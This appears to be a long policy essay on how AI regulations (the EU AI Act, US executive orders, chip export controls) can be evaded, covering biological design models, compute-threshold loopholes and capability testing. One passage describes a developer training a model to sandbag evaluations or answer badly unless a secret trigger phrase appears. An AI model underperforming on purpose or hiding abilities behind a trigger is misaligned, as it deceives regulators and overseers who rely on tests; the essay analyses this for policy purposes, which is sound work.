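The evidence is strongest for fine-tuned models in law, medicine and coding, because researchers have compared them directly with general models. Fine-tuned models are also probably the most common kind of model sold as narrow. According to Michaud and colleagues, developers who want a domain-specific model typically fine-tune a general one instead of training one from scratch.

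A regulator that doubts a narrow label can first ask which model the developer started with. If that model was general-purpose, the regulator can test it and the specialised version on a few hundred questions from unrelated fields, phrased in several ways and in more than one language. If the specialised version does about as well as the original, the regulator can reject the label without deciding exactly how many tasks make a model general.

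## Can a model that really is narrow still be dangerous?

A narrow model can be dangerous if the one thing it does well can be misused. Models trained on DNA and protein data are the clearest example. Scientists use them to develop medicines and vaccines, but some of the same abilities could help someone make a disease more harmful. These models fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models without any relabeling, because "a model for biology" describes them accurately.

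### What biological models do and how large they are

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and DNA as a string made up of four different letters. A model can learn from these strings much as a language model learns from sentences, by predicting missing pieces. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the best-known examples, ESM3, made by the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of the information about a protein's sequence, three-dimensional shape and function, and the model fills in the rest. A scientist can therefore ask for a new protein with a certain function and test thousands of variants on a computer before making any.

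Most biological models are small. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey by the research group Epoch AI, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Compute estimates exist for only a few of them and range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. The largest training runs in biology are about a hundred times smaller than those for frontier models.

Some biological models exceed the 10^23 FLOP threshold in the European Commission's indicative criterion for general-purpose models. The largest version of ESM3 has 98 billion parameters and took about 10^24 FLOP to train, according to *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025). Epoch AI also lists Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters, and an xTrimo model with 100 billion. Both are probably above the threshold too, because by the Commission's formula a model of Evo 2's size passes it after training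 on about 420 billion tokens, and one of xTrimo's size after about 170 billion.

Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters, but this is probably a mistake. They report 771 billion tokens of training data. One pass through that data would take the smallest version

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

and it would need about 165 passes to reach the reported figure. The largest version would need fewer than three. The difference matters because the smallest version is the one that anyone can download, and its compute is probably well below 10^23 FLOP.

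### Why the EU's rules leave them out

Under the AI Act, only a general-purpose model can be a systemic-risk model. The developer of a biological model therefore has to assess and reduce the risk of misuse only if the model meets both definitions.

ESM3 doesn't meet the indicative criterion at any level of compute, because it produces protein sequences and structures instead of language, images or video. None of the Commission's examples is a biological model. The closest is a model of "physical systems" trained with 10^24 FLOP, which the Commission excludes if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. Designing proteins or genomes also isn't among the uses the Act lists as high-risk.

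Legislators considered biological models when they wrote the EU AI Act. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating systemic-risk models, gives "biological sequences" as an example of a type of input or output. But the annex applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission could use it to designate a chatbot that also reads DNA, but not a model that reads only DNA, even if that model is better at designing genomes.

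Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, suggests two ways for the AI Office to close the gap without changing the law. The first is to announce that "language" includes the language of proteins and DNA. The guidelines don't restrict the word to human language, and they already count computer code as text. However, the Commission's reasons for choosing language, described earlier, suggest that it meant language people can read. Hopkins's reading would also be hard to limit to proteins and DNA. Players can write down a chess game as a string of symbols, yet the Commission says a chess model doesn't generate language.

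She also suggests using the exception for models that miss the criterion but can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 can generate new sequences, predict a protein's shape, find a sequence that fits a given shape and label a protein's function. Whether these are distinct tasks or all just protein design depends on how finely one divides tasks, a problem that also arises with legal and coding models. Recital 98 supports Hopkins's view, since even the smallest ESM3 has more than a billion parameters.

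Hopkins goes further and argues that a narrower biological model should qualify if other models can use its output, for example when one model designs a genome and another predicts its properties. This argument is less convincing because almost any program's output can be another program's input, and the Act requires the model itself to be both competent at many tasks and easy to integrate.

Classifying ESM3 as general-purpose would also achieve little by itself, because none of the four basic duties requires a test for dangerous abilities. ESM3 is below 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission would also have to designate it as a systemic-risk model. Qureshi and colleagues regard designation as the easiest short-term remedy. They also suggest amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. Legislators would then have to change the definition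 of systemic risk, because Article 3(65) limits it to risks specific to general-purpose models.

Even under a broader definition, many biological models might be exempt because the Act excludes scientific research, and Epoch AI finds that universities produce most publicly documented biological models. Hopkins notes that the exemption doesn't cover commercial models such as the largest ESM3. Companies make a much larger share of the most notable models, so a broader definition could still cover some of the most important models.

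### How many are risky, and how many have safeguards?

RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 leading biological tools for dangerous capabilities and potential for misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of them as "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 as "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case assessment.

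The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source and therefore available to anyone. These percentages correspond to 13 of 57 tools and 8 of those 13, so the report is almost certainly citing the same ratings rather than independently confirming them.

Safeguards are rare. The same report cites another study that found them in only 3% of 375 biological tools. Epoch AI's larger survey gives a similar figure, 3.2%, but its sample includes frontier language models as well as specialised biological ones:

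| Epoch AI's finding | Share |
|---|---|
| All 1,196 models: some documented safeguard | 3.2% |
| All 1,196 models: documented risk assessment before release | 2.5% |
| Frontier language models: some documented safeguard | 95% |
| Other biological models: some documented safeguard | 1.4% |

The difference between the last two rows is consistent with the legal gap, but doesn't show that the law caused it. Frontier language models come from large companies that have made safety commitments and face public scrutiny, while many biological models come from university groups with few staff.

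The survey may also have missed some safeguards. Epoch AI used language models to search the papers and checked by hand every safeguard the models flagged, but it didn't read all the remaining papers to look for others. Many of the surveyed models may also be harmless enough not to need safeguards. The share of high-risk tools with safeguards would be a more useful figure, but outsiders can't calculate it from Epoch AI's public database because the group removed the safeguard information and shares it only on request.

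Researchers disagree about how much danger these tools add. Qureshi and colleagues compared ESM3's abilities with seven steps that an attacker would have to complete, and judged that it could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and untested in practice. According to them, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin and colleagues, 2024) concludes that current biological tools are capable but unlikely to increase the real-world risk. The ratings and surveys therefore show that some tools have worrying abilities and few have safeguards, but they don't show that an attack using them is likely.

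### Is generality the wrong trigger?

Bengio's case for favouring specialised AI, described earlier, rests on the idea that a model that knows less about the world can do less harm. Hopkins's distinction between language models and biological models limits this argument. Language models could help more people succeed in a biological attack by explaining what those people don't know, while biological models could make an attack or a laboratory accident far more severe.

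Generality is a reasonable trigger for rules on the first danger, because a model that can explain laboratory work to a beginner needs language and broad knowledge, so it will usually be general-purpose. But the severity of a disease doesn't depend on whether the model that helped design it can do other tasks. A law that covers only models with a wide range of abilities will miss a model that is dangerous because it does one thing extremely well.

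Such a law can also treat equally dangerous models differently. If EvolutionaryScale added a chat function to its largest model, the product would move closer to the EU's general-purpose category, although its ability to design proteins would not change. Removing the chat function would move it away again. The product would then really be more specialised, not just relabelled, but the change would do little to reduce the danger that worries Hopkins.

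One alternative is to look at a model's training data. Black, Webster and colleagues (2026) write that the type of data is "intimately tied" to a model's abilities, including those that raise biosecurity concerns. The US government had already relied on this link in a rule that applied to narrow models.

### The American threshold for biological data

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) required developers to report on certain powerful models. The threshold was normally 10^26 operations, but 10^23, a thousand times lower, for a model trained "using primarily biological sequence data". Both figures were meant to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce set more detailed technical conditions.

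Companies had to tell the government what training they planned, who owned the model's parameters and how those parameters were protected from theft. They also had to report the results of safety tests, including tests of whether the model made it easier to develop biological weapons. The order didn't require them to get permission to train or release a model. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, an analysis from Georgetown University, points out that biological models would face more oversight than general-purpose ones.

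Calling a model narrow gave its developer no advantage under this test, because the test depended on the data and compute used in training. A developer that truthfully said it had trained its model only on DNA would have confirmed that the lower threshold applied, and a false description would not have changed which threshold applied.

The word "primarily" left more room for evasion. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations on 45% DNA sequences and 55% ordinary text. If "primarily" means more than half, the threshold for this model is 10^26, and the developer doesn't have to report it. Yet the model may have learned as much from the DNA as a model trained on the same DNA alone. The order also mentioned only sequence data, so it was unclear how to count information about a protein's shape or function, which ESM3 also uses.

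The threshold also missed small models. Epoch AI says that progress in biological AI seems to depend more on the availability and quality of data than on compute, and that compute may matter even less for abilities that could be misused. If so, a threshold of 10^23 would have covered the largest models but not necessarily the most dangerous ones. The free version of ESM3 would probably have been below it.

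President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the AGORA database lists it as defunct. The later American laws and orders compared earlier have no equivalent threshold. Applied to ESM3, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Largest ESM3, about 10^24 FLOP | Free version, probably below 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose tier | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| EU, systemic-risk tier | Not covered unless general-purpose and designated | Not covered unless general-purpose and designated |
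| California and New York (amended) | Not covered | Not covered |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Probably covered | Probably not covered |

### Expert users, medical benefits and the wrong duties

There are good reasons not to regulate biological models as if they were chatbots. A beginner can ask a chatbot a question in plain English, but a protein model returns sequences and coordinates that mean little to someone without training. An attacker would also need materials and a laboratory. Qureshi and colleagues accept that these remain significant obstacles.

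AI agents are weakening the argument about expertise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from an industry body for leading AI companies, explains that an agent can choose a suitable biological tool, tell a person how to use it and translate its inputs and outputs. In recent evaluations, agents could already do the first steps of choosing and operating several such tools. They can reduce the training a person needs to use the software, though they don't provide a laboratory.

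The agent's developer might have duties under the AI Act even if the biological tool's developer has none, because a general-purpose model's access to tools can count towards its designation. Those duties would address only part of the danger, since an expert could still use the biological tool directly.

The tools' benefits are a stronger reason for caution about regulating them. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, RAND Europe, 2026) notes that they could speed up work on drugs and vaccines by providing insights that once took years of experiments. A RAND report from August 2026 recommends protecting the tools and datasets that contribute to current medical advances, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). If the rules make access slow or expensive, they will mostly affect people trying to cure diseases. Hopkins replies that the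 strictest EU duties would apply only to the most powerful models and that the research exemption would protect academic work. But that exemption would also cover some of the models that worry her.

Several of the general-purpose duties would also fit badly. A copyright policy does little for safety when the training data consists of protein sequences. Chatbot developers rely heavily on training a model to refuse harmful requests, but according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), biological models can't assess a user's intent or refuse a request. Most of the protection therefore has to come from outside the model, such as controls on who can use it and monitoring of what they do.

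Some developers already use such measures. EvolutionaryScale offers the larger versions of ESM3 only through an API with safety filters, and Google DeepMind restricts its protein-design model AlphaProteo to selected researchers. For the free version of ESM3, EvolutionaryScale left certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences out of the training data. Epoch AI warns that users can undo this kind of protection by training a downloaded model further, so it is weaker than controlled access.

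These objections mainly concern which duties to impose, and don't show that biological models need none. The systemic-risk duties to test a model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents would suit a high-risk biological model much better than a duty to have a copyright policy would. They would be too burdensome for most of the models in Epoch AI's survey. A rule could apply these duties only to tools that experts rate as high-risk, which would spare most researchers but require someone to keep the ratings up to date. RAND is building an observatory that would update them, partly through automated searches for new tools.

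The EU may also regulate the step from a computer design to a physical product. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025. According to *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, it would introduce screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk biotechnology products and for machines that make DNA. These checks would apply whether a customer's design came from a narrow model, a general one or no AI at all. An advisory group would also monitor the risks from AI models in biology, but this monitoring would not require developers to test their models before release.

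## Which is harder to evade, a test of capability or a test of purpose?

The developer of a biological model can stay outside the EU's general-purpose rules just by describing the model accurately. A developer whose model the rules cover has to change something to avoid them, such as the description, the amount of training or the model itself, and will usually choose the easiest change that works. A legal test is therefore hard to evade when it depends on a feature that is difficult to change.

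### When does evasion pay?

A company gains from evasion when the cost of changing the tested feature, plus the expected penalty, is less than the compliance cost it saves:

C + p × F < S

C is the cost of the change, including any profit the company loses because the product gets worse or reaches fewer customers. The expected penalty is p, the chance of a fine, multiplied by F, the size of the fine. S is what the company would have spent on compliance.

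Suppose compliance would cost a company EUR 3 million over a model's lifetime and the likely fine is EUR 5 million. The figures in the table are invented, and each row assumes the law tests the feature the company changes.

| What the company does | Cost of the change (EUR million) | Chance of a fine | Expected penalty (EUR million) | Total (EUR million) | Cheaper than complying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
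| Rewrites the label | 0.1 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Cuts compute to just below a threshold | 1.0 | 2% | 0.1 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Removes an ability | 6.0 | 2% | 0.1 | 6.1 | No |

A company can have a lawyer and a web designer rewrite the label. Cutting compute makes the model slightly worse, so the company loses some sales. Removing an ability requires paying for research and retraining, and may damage the abilities customers want. Rewriting the label carries the highest risk of a fine, because a salesperson may later promise something the label excludes. The other two changes are lawful if the company measures compute and abilities honestly.

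To make the new label unprofitable, the authorities would have to raise the chance of a fine above (S − C)/F, which is (3 − 0.1)/5, or 58%. With a fine of EUR 15 million, the EU's maximum for a general-purpose provider with a turnover of up to EUR 500 million, the threshold would fall to 19%. With a fine of EUR 1 million, about the size of New York's $1 million maximum for a first violation, evasion would pay even if the fine were certain.

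These figures somewhat overstate the appeal of evasion, because authorities that catch a company will usually also make it comply from then on, and some customers may leave.

### The case for testing capability

A test of capability is harder to evade than a test of purpose. A company can quickly change a model's stated purpose without changing the product. The pruning and unlearning experiments suggest that removing abilities is much harder, because the skills that make a legal assistant useful, such as reading closely and reasoning through an argument, are also useful for many other tasks. A developer that does remove a model's broader abilities has narrowed it in the way Bengio hoped the law would encourage.

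A capability test also makes it unlawful to avoid the rules by relabelling a model. A company can comply with a purpose test by rewriting its description and sticking to it, but under a capability test it remains in breach for as long as the model keeps its abilities, and a regulator could discover this years later by testing the model.

But that only deters companies if a regulator is likely to run the test, and a provider that wrongly decides its model is narrow doesn't have to tell the AI Office. If the chance of a fine is 10%, relabelling still costs EUR 0.6 million, which is less than complying, even though it is now illegal. Regulators also seldom measure ability directly and mostly rely on training compute, which a developer can reduce without making the model less capable.

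### How compute thresholds miss capable models

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines several ways to get more capability from less training. The best known is distillation. In one set of experiments the paper cites, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. If that held for the largest models, a developer could match a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP using 8 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

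They suggest that the saving could be as much as tenfold, but the evidence for this is weaker. Part of it is a comparison of model sizes. TinyBERT, for example, is 7.5 times smaller than the language model it learned from, but this doesn't show that the two are equally capable. The better evidence comes from agents trained by reward. In one experiment, agents that learned from already trained "teachers" caught up with agents trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps, and then surpassed them.

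A developer could stay below the threshold by training a large "incognito" teacher model, never releasing it, and selling only a smaller model distilled from it. In the EU, the Commission might treat the two as the same model because one provider made both. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that this principle doesn't apply when another provider does the distilling, even though the small model probably inherits the large one's risks in either case. They add that the largest developers don't seem able to stop others from distilling their models.

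A developer can also use model expansion, which means adding untrained parameters to a trained model and continuing to train it. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the training compute, depending on the method. EU law probably counts both rounds of training towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but it doesn't adjust for the saving. If the saving were 50%, a developer could get the performance of a model trained with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and report 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

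Further training by another company can also matter more than its compute suggests. Using a formula that relates a language model's prediction error to its training compute, Pistillo and Villalobos calculate that 14.4% more compute lowers the error by 2%, the smallest improvement they consider statistically reliable:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

By the same formula, a company that stayed just under the EU's one-third limit for modifiers could lower the error by about 4%, twice the detectable amount, without becoming a provider. The formula describes further training of the same general kind. Some specialised methods achieve much larger gains with less compute, and Pistillo and Villalobos mention one that greatly improved a model's results on practical tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

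### Extra computation at the time of use

A developer can also use more compute when the model answers a question, for instance by having it write many solutions and pick the best. None of the thresholds that Pistillo and Villalobos examine counts this compute. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount per request can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^26.

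For most tasks the gains level off after that, except in mathematics and coding, where running a model with 100,000 to a million times the usual compute can reduce the compute needed to train it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. A compute threshold is therefore least reliable for coding models, which are also among the most likely to carry a domain label.

With this method, the developer pays for extra compute on every answer. If an ordinary answer costs a tenth of a cent, one that takes 1,000 times the compute costs a dollar. Few people would pay that for a recipe, but a criminal looking for a flaw in a bank's software might pay much more. The method is therefore too expensive for a cheap chatbot with millions of users, but practical for the rare tasks that worry regulators most.

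Most developers use these techniques to save money or improve their products, regardless of the law. In the cost model, C can be negative, because the developer saves on training as well as on compliance. A capable model can end up below a threshold even if no one tried to evade the rules.

### Is compute still worth measuring?

Supporters of compute thresholds answer that the thresholds are only a first filter. Developers can calculate training compute objectively and early, and outsiders can check it, as Meyers and colleagues acknowledge. In the EU, the Commission can designate a general-purpose model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic-risk model. The laws in California and New York have no such provision, so they don't cover a distilled model that stays below 10^26 operations, however capable it is.

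Meyers and colleagues object that a threshold makes companies and authorities focus their effort on the number instead of the model. They expect the EU's 10^25 figure to become less important as the AI Office learns to judge models more directly. They suggest that the number of users would be another simple threshold and "much harder to game". Amazon and Microsoft were among their project's supporters, although CERRE, the think tank that published it, says its research is independent.

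A count of users may be harder to manipulate, but it measures how widely a model is used rather than what it can do. A biological design tool with 200 expert users could be more dangerous than a homework assistant with 20 million. Users can also be counted only after release, when it may be too late to recall a downloadable model.

### How weak testing understates ability

A regulator could test what a model can do instead of relying on proxies. But a test can easily make a model look less capable than it is. Passing shows that the model has the ability, but a model may fail either because it lacks the ability or because the tester didn't find the right way to bring it out.

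The number of attempts can decide the result. Suppose a coding model finds a certain security flaw in 2% of its attempts. A tester who tries once will probably conclude that it can't find the flaw. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

An attacker who can automatically check whether each attempt worked needs only one success. The tester and the attacker use the same model, but the attacker is willing to pay for more computation.

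Testers can also miss abilities that a little training would reveal. Pistillo and Villalobos compare three families of fine-tuned language models with their originals. Fine-tuning improved the scores and in every case took less than 10% of the original compute. A tester who examined only the originals would have underestimated what a customer could soon do with them. In a related problem, some of the legal and medical models described earlier became less willing to attempt incomplete requests but kept most of their knowledge.

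Honest developers can make these mistakes too. A company that sells a medical model has little commercial reason to find out how well the model writes software, and it may conclude from a few badly phrased programming questions that the model is narrow.

A dishonest developer could produce low scores on purpose by training the model to refuse everything outside its field, or to answer badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. Suppose this costs EUR 0.3 million and carries a 10% chance of the same EUR 5 million fine. The expected total is EUR 0.8 million, compared with EUR 6.1 million for actually removing the ability. A capability test is therefore only as hard to evade as it is to fail on purpose. The tester could make this deception riskier by briefly fine-tuning the model on the missing subject, the check described earlier for narrowed models, but would need access to the model's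 parameters or to a fine-tuning service.

### The chip export controls

US export controls on AI chips come close to a natural experiment. The government set limits on performance, companies designed chips to fit them, and the government then added a test of purpose. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the original limits in October 2022. They applied to a chip's total performance and how fast it exchanged data with other chips.

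Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed special versions for China to avoid the second limit, according to CSET's analysis of the controls. Export Compliance Daily identifies them as the A800 and H800. Designing them this way was legal. But a year after its first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in a revised rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), that chips outside its controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

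The revision dropped the limit on data exchange and added two criteria. One was performance density, which is a chip's total performance divided by its area in square millimetres. The other was whether the company had "designed or marketed" the chip for data centres. The table shows the main results for exports to China, based on CSET's account:

| Total performance and density | Data-centre chip | Other chip, such as one for gaming |
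|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more, at any density | Full licence, usually refused | Expedited licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800, density of at least 5.92 | Full licence, usually refused | No licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800, density from 1.6 to 5.92 | Expedited licence | No licence |

The density criterion was meant to stop customers from combining many small chips, but it also made redesign more expensive. For example, a data-centre chip with a performance of 3,000 and an area of 500 square millimetres has a density of 3,000/500 = 6, so it needs a full licence. The designer could get an expedited licence by enlarging the chip to 600 square millimetres, which lowers the density to 5. To avoid a licence altogether, the designer would have to enlarge it to more than 1,875 square millimetres, almost four times the original area, without adding any performance.

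### What the purpose test added

The agency needed the purpose criterion because its new performance limit would, on its own, have covered gaming chips, which officials didn't want to control. CSET thinks they lowered the limit from 4,800 to 1,600 to catch weaker data-centre chips. The purpose test therefore reduced the number of chips the rule covered unnecessarily, while the agency used the performance limits to identify which chips were worth controlling.

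A false label would have been useful in the middle row of the table, where calling a data-centre chip a gaming chip could remove the need for a licence. The agency made this harder by considering design as well as marketing. A chip with a high-bandwidth connection socket can count as a data-centre product even if it is advertised only for gaming. At the top level of performance, a chip labelled for gaming still needs a licence, but an expedited one instead of a full one.

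The agency later relied even less on what chip designers said. A January 2025 rule covers companies that manufacture or package chips for designers (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). When these companies want to export certain advanced chips, the agency presumes that the chips are controlled data-centre chips, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The companies can overcome the presumption, but in November 2026 the agency narrowed the ways to do so for some designers, depending on where the designer or its parent company is located.

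### Later redesigns and the position in 2026

After the 2023 revision, Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, specifically to meet the US limits. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration stopped exports of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed that decision three months later.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy for some stronger chips, including Nvidia's H200. It now decides licence applications for China case by case if a chip's total performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits this treatment to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. The exporter must explain any changes to the chip's specifications, and an independent American laboratory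 must test a sample that it chooses itself.

These conditions make it hard to design a chip to fit the new limits. They also go well beyond the EU's rules for AI models, which let a provider classify its own model without having anyone check the result. There has been little practical experience with the conditions so far. In July, a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

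Chinese companies could also avoid importing chips by renting time on them in other countries. CSET pointed out this gap in its analysis of the 2023 revision, and the Bureau of Industry and Security addressed it with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the aim is to prevent companies from circumventing the controls this way. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the same rule requires licences for sales to five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

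The remote-access rule has its own threshold. It applies to data centres that provide companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries with more than 12 million units of total performance, equivalent to 2,500 chips at the old limit of 4,800 units each. Operators can't avoid it by dividing the work among linked data centres. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advised operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to such customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, but it shows how quickly companies start planning around a threshold.

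The chip case is good evidence that companies will redesign a product to fit a performance limit when enough money is at stake, but it is weaker evidence about AI models. Nvidia stood to lose sales in a huge market, while most AI developers would save only the cost of compliance. A chip's speed can also be measured far more reliably than a model's generality. Because the agency changed several criteria at once, nobody can say how much the purpose test achieved by itself.

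### What a false purpose costs the seller

One advantage of a test of purpose over a compute threshold is that distillation, expansion and longer reasoning don't affect it. If a company sells public authorities an AI system for deciding who gets housing benefit, the system is on the EU's high-risk list whether its model took 10^25 FLOP to train or a few minutes on a laptop. The amount of compute also makes no difference to the harm a family suffers if it wrongly loses its benefit.

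Stating a false purpose can also cost more than the EUR 0.1 million in the first table, because a company can't openly sell a product for a use it has excluded. Suppose the company could earn EUR 4 million in profit by selling its assistant to recruitment departments. If it excludes recruitment to avoid the high-risk duties and loses all those customers, the total cost rises from EUR 0.6 million to EUR 4.6 million, which is more than complying would cost.

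How many customers the company loses depends on the product. A tool that connects to a job-application database and produces ranked lists is hard to sell without mentioning recruitment. Employers already know that a general chatbot can read CVs, so many will buy it without any advertising. If three quarters of the recruitment customers still bought it, the company would lose only EUR 1 million in profit, and the total cost of EUR 1.6 million would again be less than the cost of complying.

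Some employers would hesitate, because a customer that uses an ordinary system for recruitment can become the provider of a high-risk system. A large employer's lawyers might reject the product for that reason, while a small employer may not know the rule. The seller would then lose some large customers because of the exclusion, and small ones would take on duties they were unlikely to fulfil.

Paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines would make a half-hearted exclusion riskier, since any marketing that contradicted it would count against the seller. The medical-device cases suggest the same. A purpose test is hardest to evade when a product is worth buying only for the regulated use, as with WHOOP's blood-pressure feature. It is easiest to evade when the product is good at nearly everything, which is a serious weakness when the test is applied to general-purpose AI.

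### The tests compared

It helps to treat compute thresholds separately from direct tests of ability, because they fail in different ways.

| | Declared purpose | Compute threshold | Measured ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of evasion | Low for versatile products; high if the seller has to advertise the regulated use | Low near the threshold or with distillation; otherwise high | High if an independent tester is thorough; low if the developer chooses the questions |
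| Detectability | Good for contradictory marketing; poor for uses that customers keep private | Good with access to training records; otherwise only estimates | Good with full access to the model; poor without it |
| Over-inclusion | Some harmless tools in sensitive fields | Large but harmless models | Depends on the tasks and the cut-off |
| Burden on small firms | Cheap to apply, but costly duties for listed uses | Almost none at 10^26; possible at 10^23 | Heavy unless someone else pays for the tests |

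Thorough, independent testing of capability is the hardest to evade, but regulators have seldom used it to decide which models a law covers. The American executive order's classified cyber tests come closest, and participation is voluntary. The two simpler tests are a threshold on training compute and the developer's stated purpose, and which is harder to evade depends on the company. A developer slightly above the threshold can get under it by training a little less, and one with access to a stronger model can do so by distilling that model. A developer far above the threshold, without a stronger model to distill, would have to give up much of its model's performance, so it would find it much easier to change the stated purpose.

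Evasion of a purpose test is in one respect easier to detect than evasion of a capability test, because competitors, journalists and customers can read a company's advertisements, while few outsiders can see its training records. But advertisements show only what the seller promises. If an employer quietly uses a chatbot to reject job applicants, the seller's advertisements will not show it, and the seller may not know.

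Even a physical measurement can depend on self-reporting. CSET notes that chip factories lack the technology to calculate performance and density from a design file, so they rely mainly on what their customers tell them. The agency therefore gave factories a simpler warning sign, requiring them to investigate when a chip combines more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory. AI regulators similarly depend on developers, who estimate their own training compute, and the Commission allows them a margin of 30%.

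Meyers and colleagues presume that EU legislators set their compute thresholds to include too many models rather than too few. That was reasonable when the aim was to miss nothing dangerous, but they think policymakers now worry more about burdening harmless models, because of concerns about Europe's competitiveness. Raising a threshold would spare some of those models, but it would also make it easier for distilled models to stay below it. A regulator that relies on compute alone can't reduce both errors by changing the threshold.

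The highest thresholds mostly don't affect small firms. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of training at 10^26 operations at around $100 million. But a company would reach the EU's threshold of 10^23 FLOP for about $114,000, at the Commission's reference rate and $2 an hour for an H100 chip. A start-up could easily spend that, and it would then need to work out whether its model was general-purpose, even if it turned out not to be.

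Combining several criteria makes a rule harder to evade but also harder to understand. After the first chip controls, one commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that only a small group of experts could fully follow them. The commenter warned that small and medium-sized firms would either not know whether they were complying or stop legitimate exports to be safe. The agency disagreed that the rules were so complex, but it simplified the calculations.

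## How could the rules be written to make relabelling pay less?

Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion parameters on 33 trillion tokens, 40% of them computer code and the rest ordinary text. The training compute is

6 × 10^12 × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 2 × 10^26 FLOP

which is above the thresholds in both the EU and California. The company sells the model only as a coding tool. Its website and contracts mention nothing but software, and a filter turns away other questions. Like the coding models that researchers have tested, it can still draft a contract or explain a diagnosis if someone gets past the filter.

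This model is general-purpose under the EU's definition, but the company can privately decide that it isn't and doesn't have to tell anyone. Lawmakers could make that decision riskier or less rewarding in several ways, and the coding tool is a useful test case for each.

### A duty to notify and justify

The most direct remedy is to require a developer to notify the AI Office in writing before release, with reasons, if its model exceeds a set compute level but the developer believes it isn't general-purpose. The Office's draft guidelines of April 2025 presumed that text and image models above 10^22 FLOP were general-purpose, and Mondaq reported that the Office considered compute "currently the best metric for legal certainty". A presumption only shifts the burden of proof, whereas with a duty to notify, the Office would also learn that there was a claim to check.

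The rules could require a developer that claims its model is narrow to prove its case and comply while it waits for a decision, as the AI Act does when a developer contests a systemic-risk classification. The developer's filing could include the compute estimate, the mix of training data, any earlier model it started from, and test results from outside the advertised field.

The maker of the coding tool would have to file test results, and honest results would show that the tool can also handle contracts and diagnoses. If the company filed nothing, the Office would only have to prove how much compute it had used, which is much easier than proving that a model is general. If the company filed false results, the Office would have a specific statement to check. Either way, a fine would become more likely, and the low chance of a fine was part of why relabelling cost so little in the earlier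 example.

Not everyone trusts compute as the trigger. In its reply to the draft, *GPAI Consultation*, the German research institution FIZ Karlsruhe answered "No" when asked whether compute was the best available metric, and objected to its use as a possible sole criterion. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that compute worked well for regulators while developers made progress mainly by scaling up the first round of training, because regulators could follow the chips and energy and roughly predict what a new model could do. A model that gets its ability from distillation or long reasoning might never reach the compute level at which its developer has to file.

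This criticism applies less to a notification duty than to most compute rules, because compute would decide only who has to explain themselves, not who bears the full duties. If a harmless weather model were included by mistake, its developer would have to do some paperwork. To limit that, lawmakers could ask for a short form above 10^23 FLOP and a full justification above 10^25. But they would have to amend the Act to create the duty, since non-binding guidelines can't do so and the existing procedure applies only to models that are already general-purpose. The duty also wouldn't help with capable models below the threshold.

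### Rules for companies instead of models

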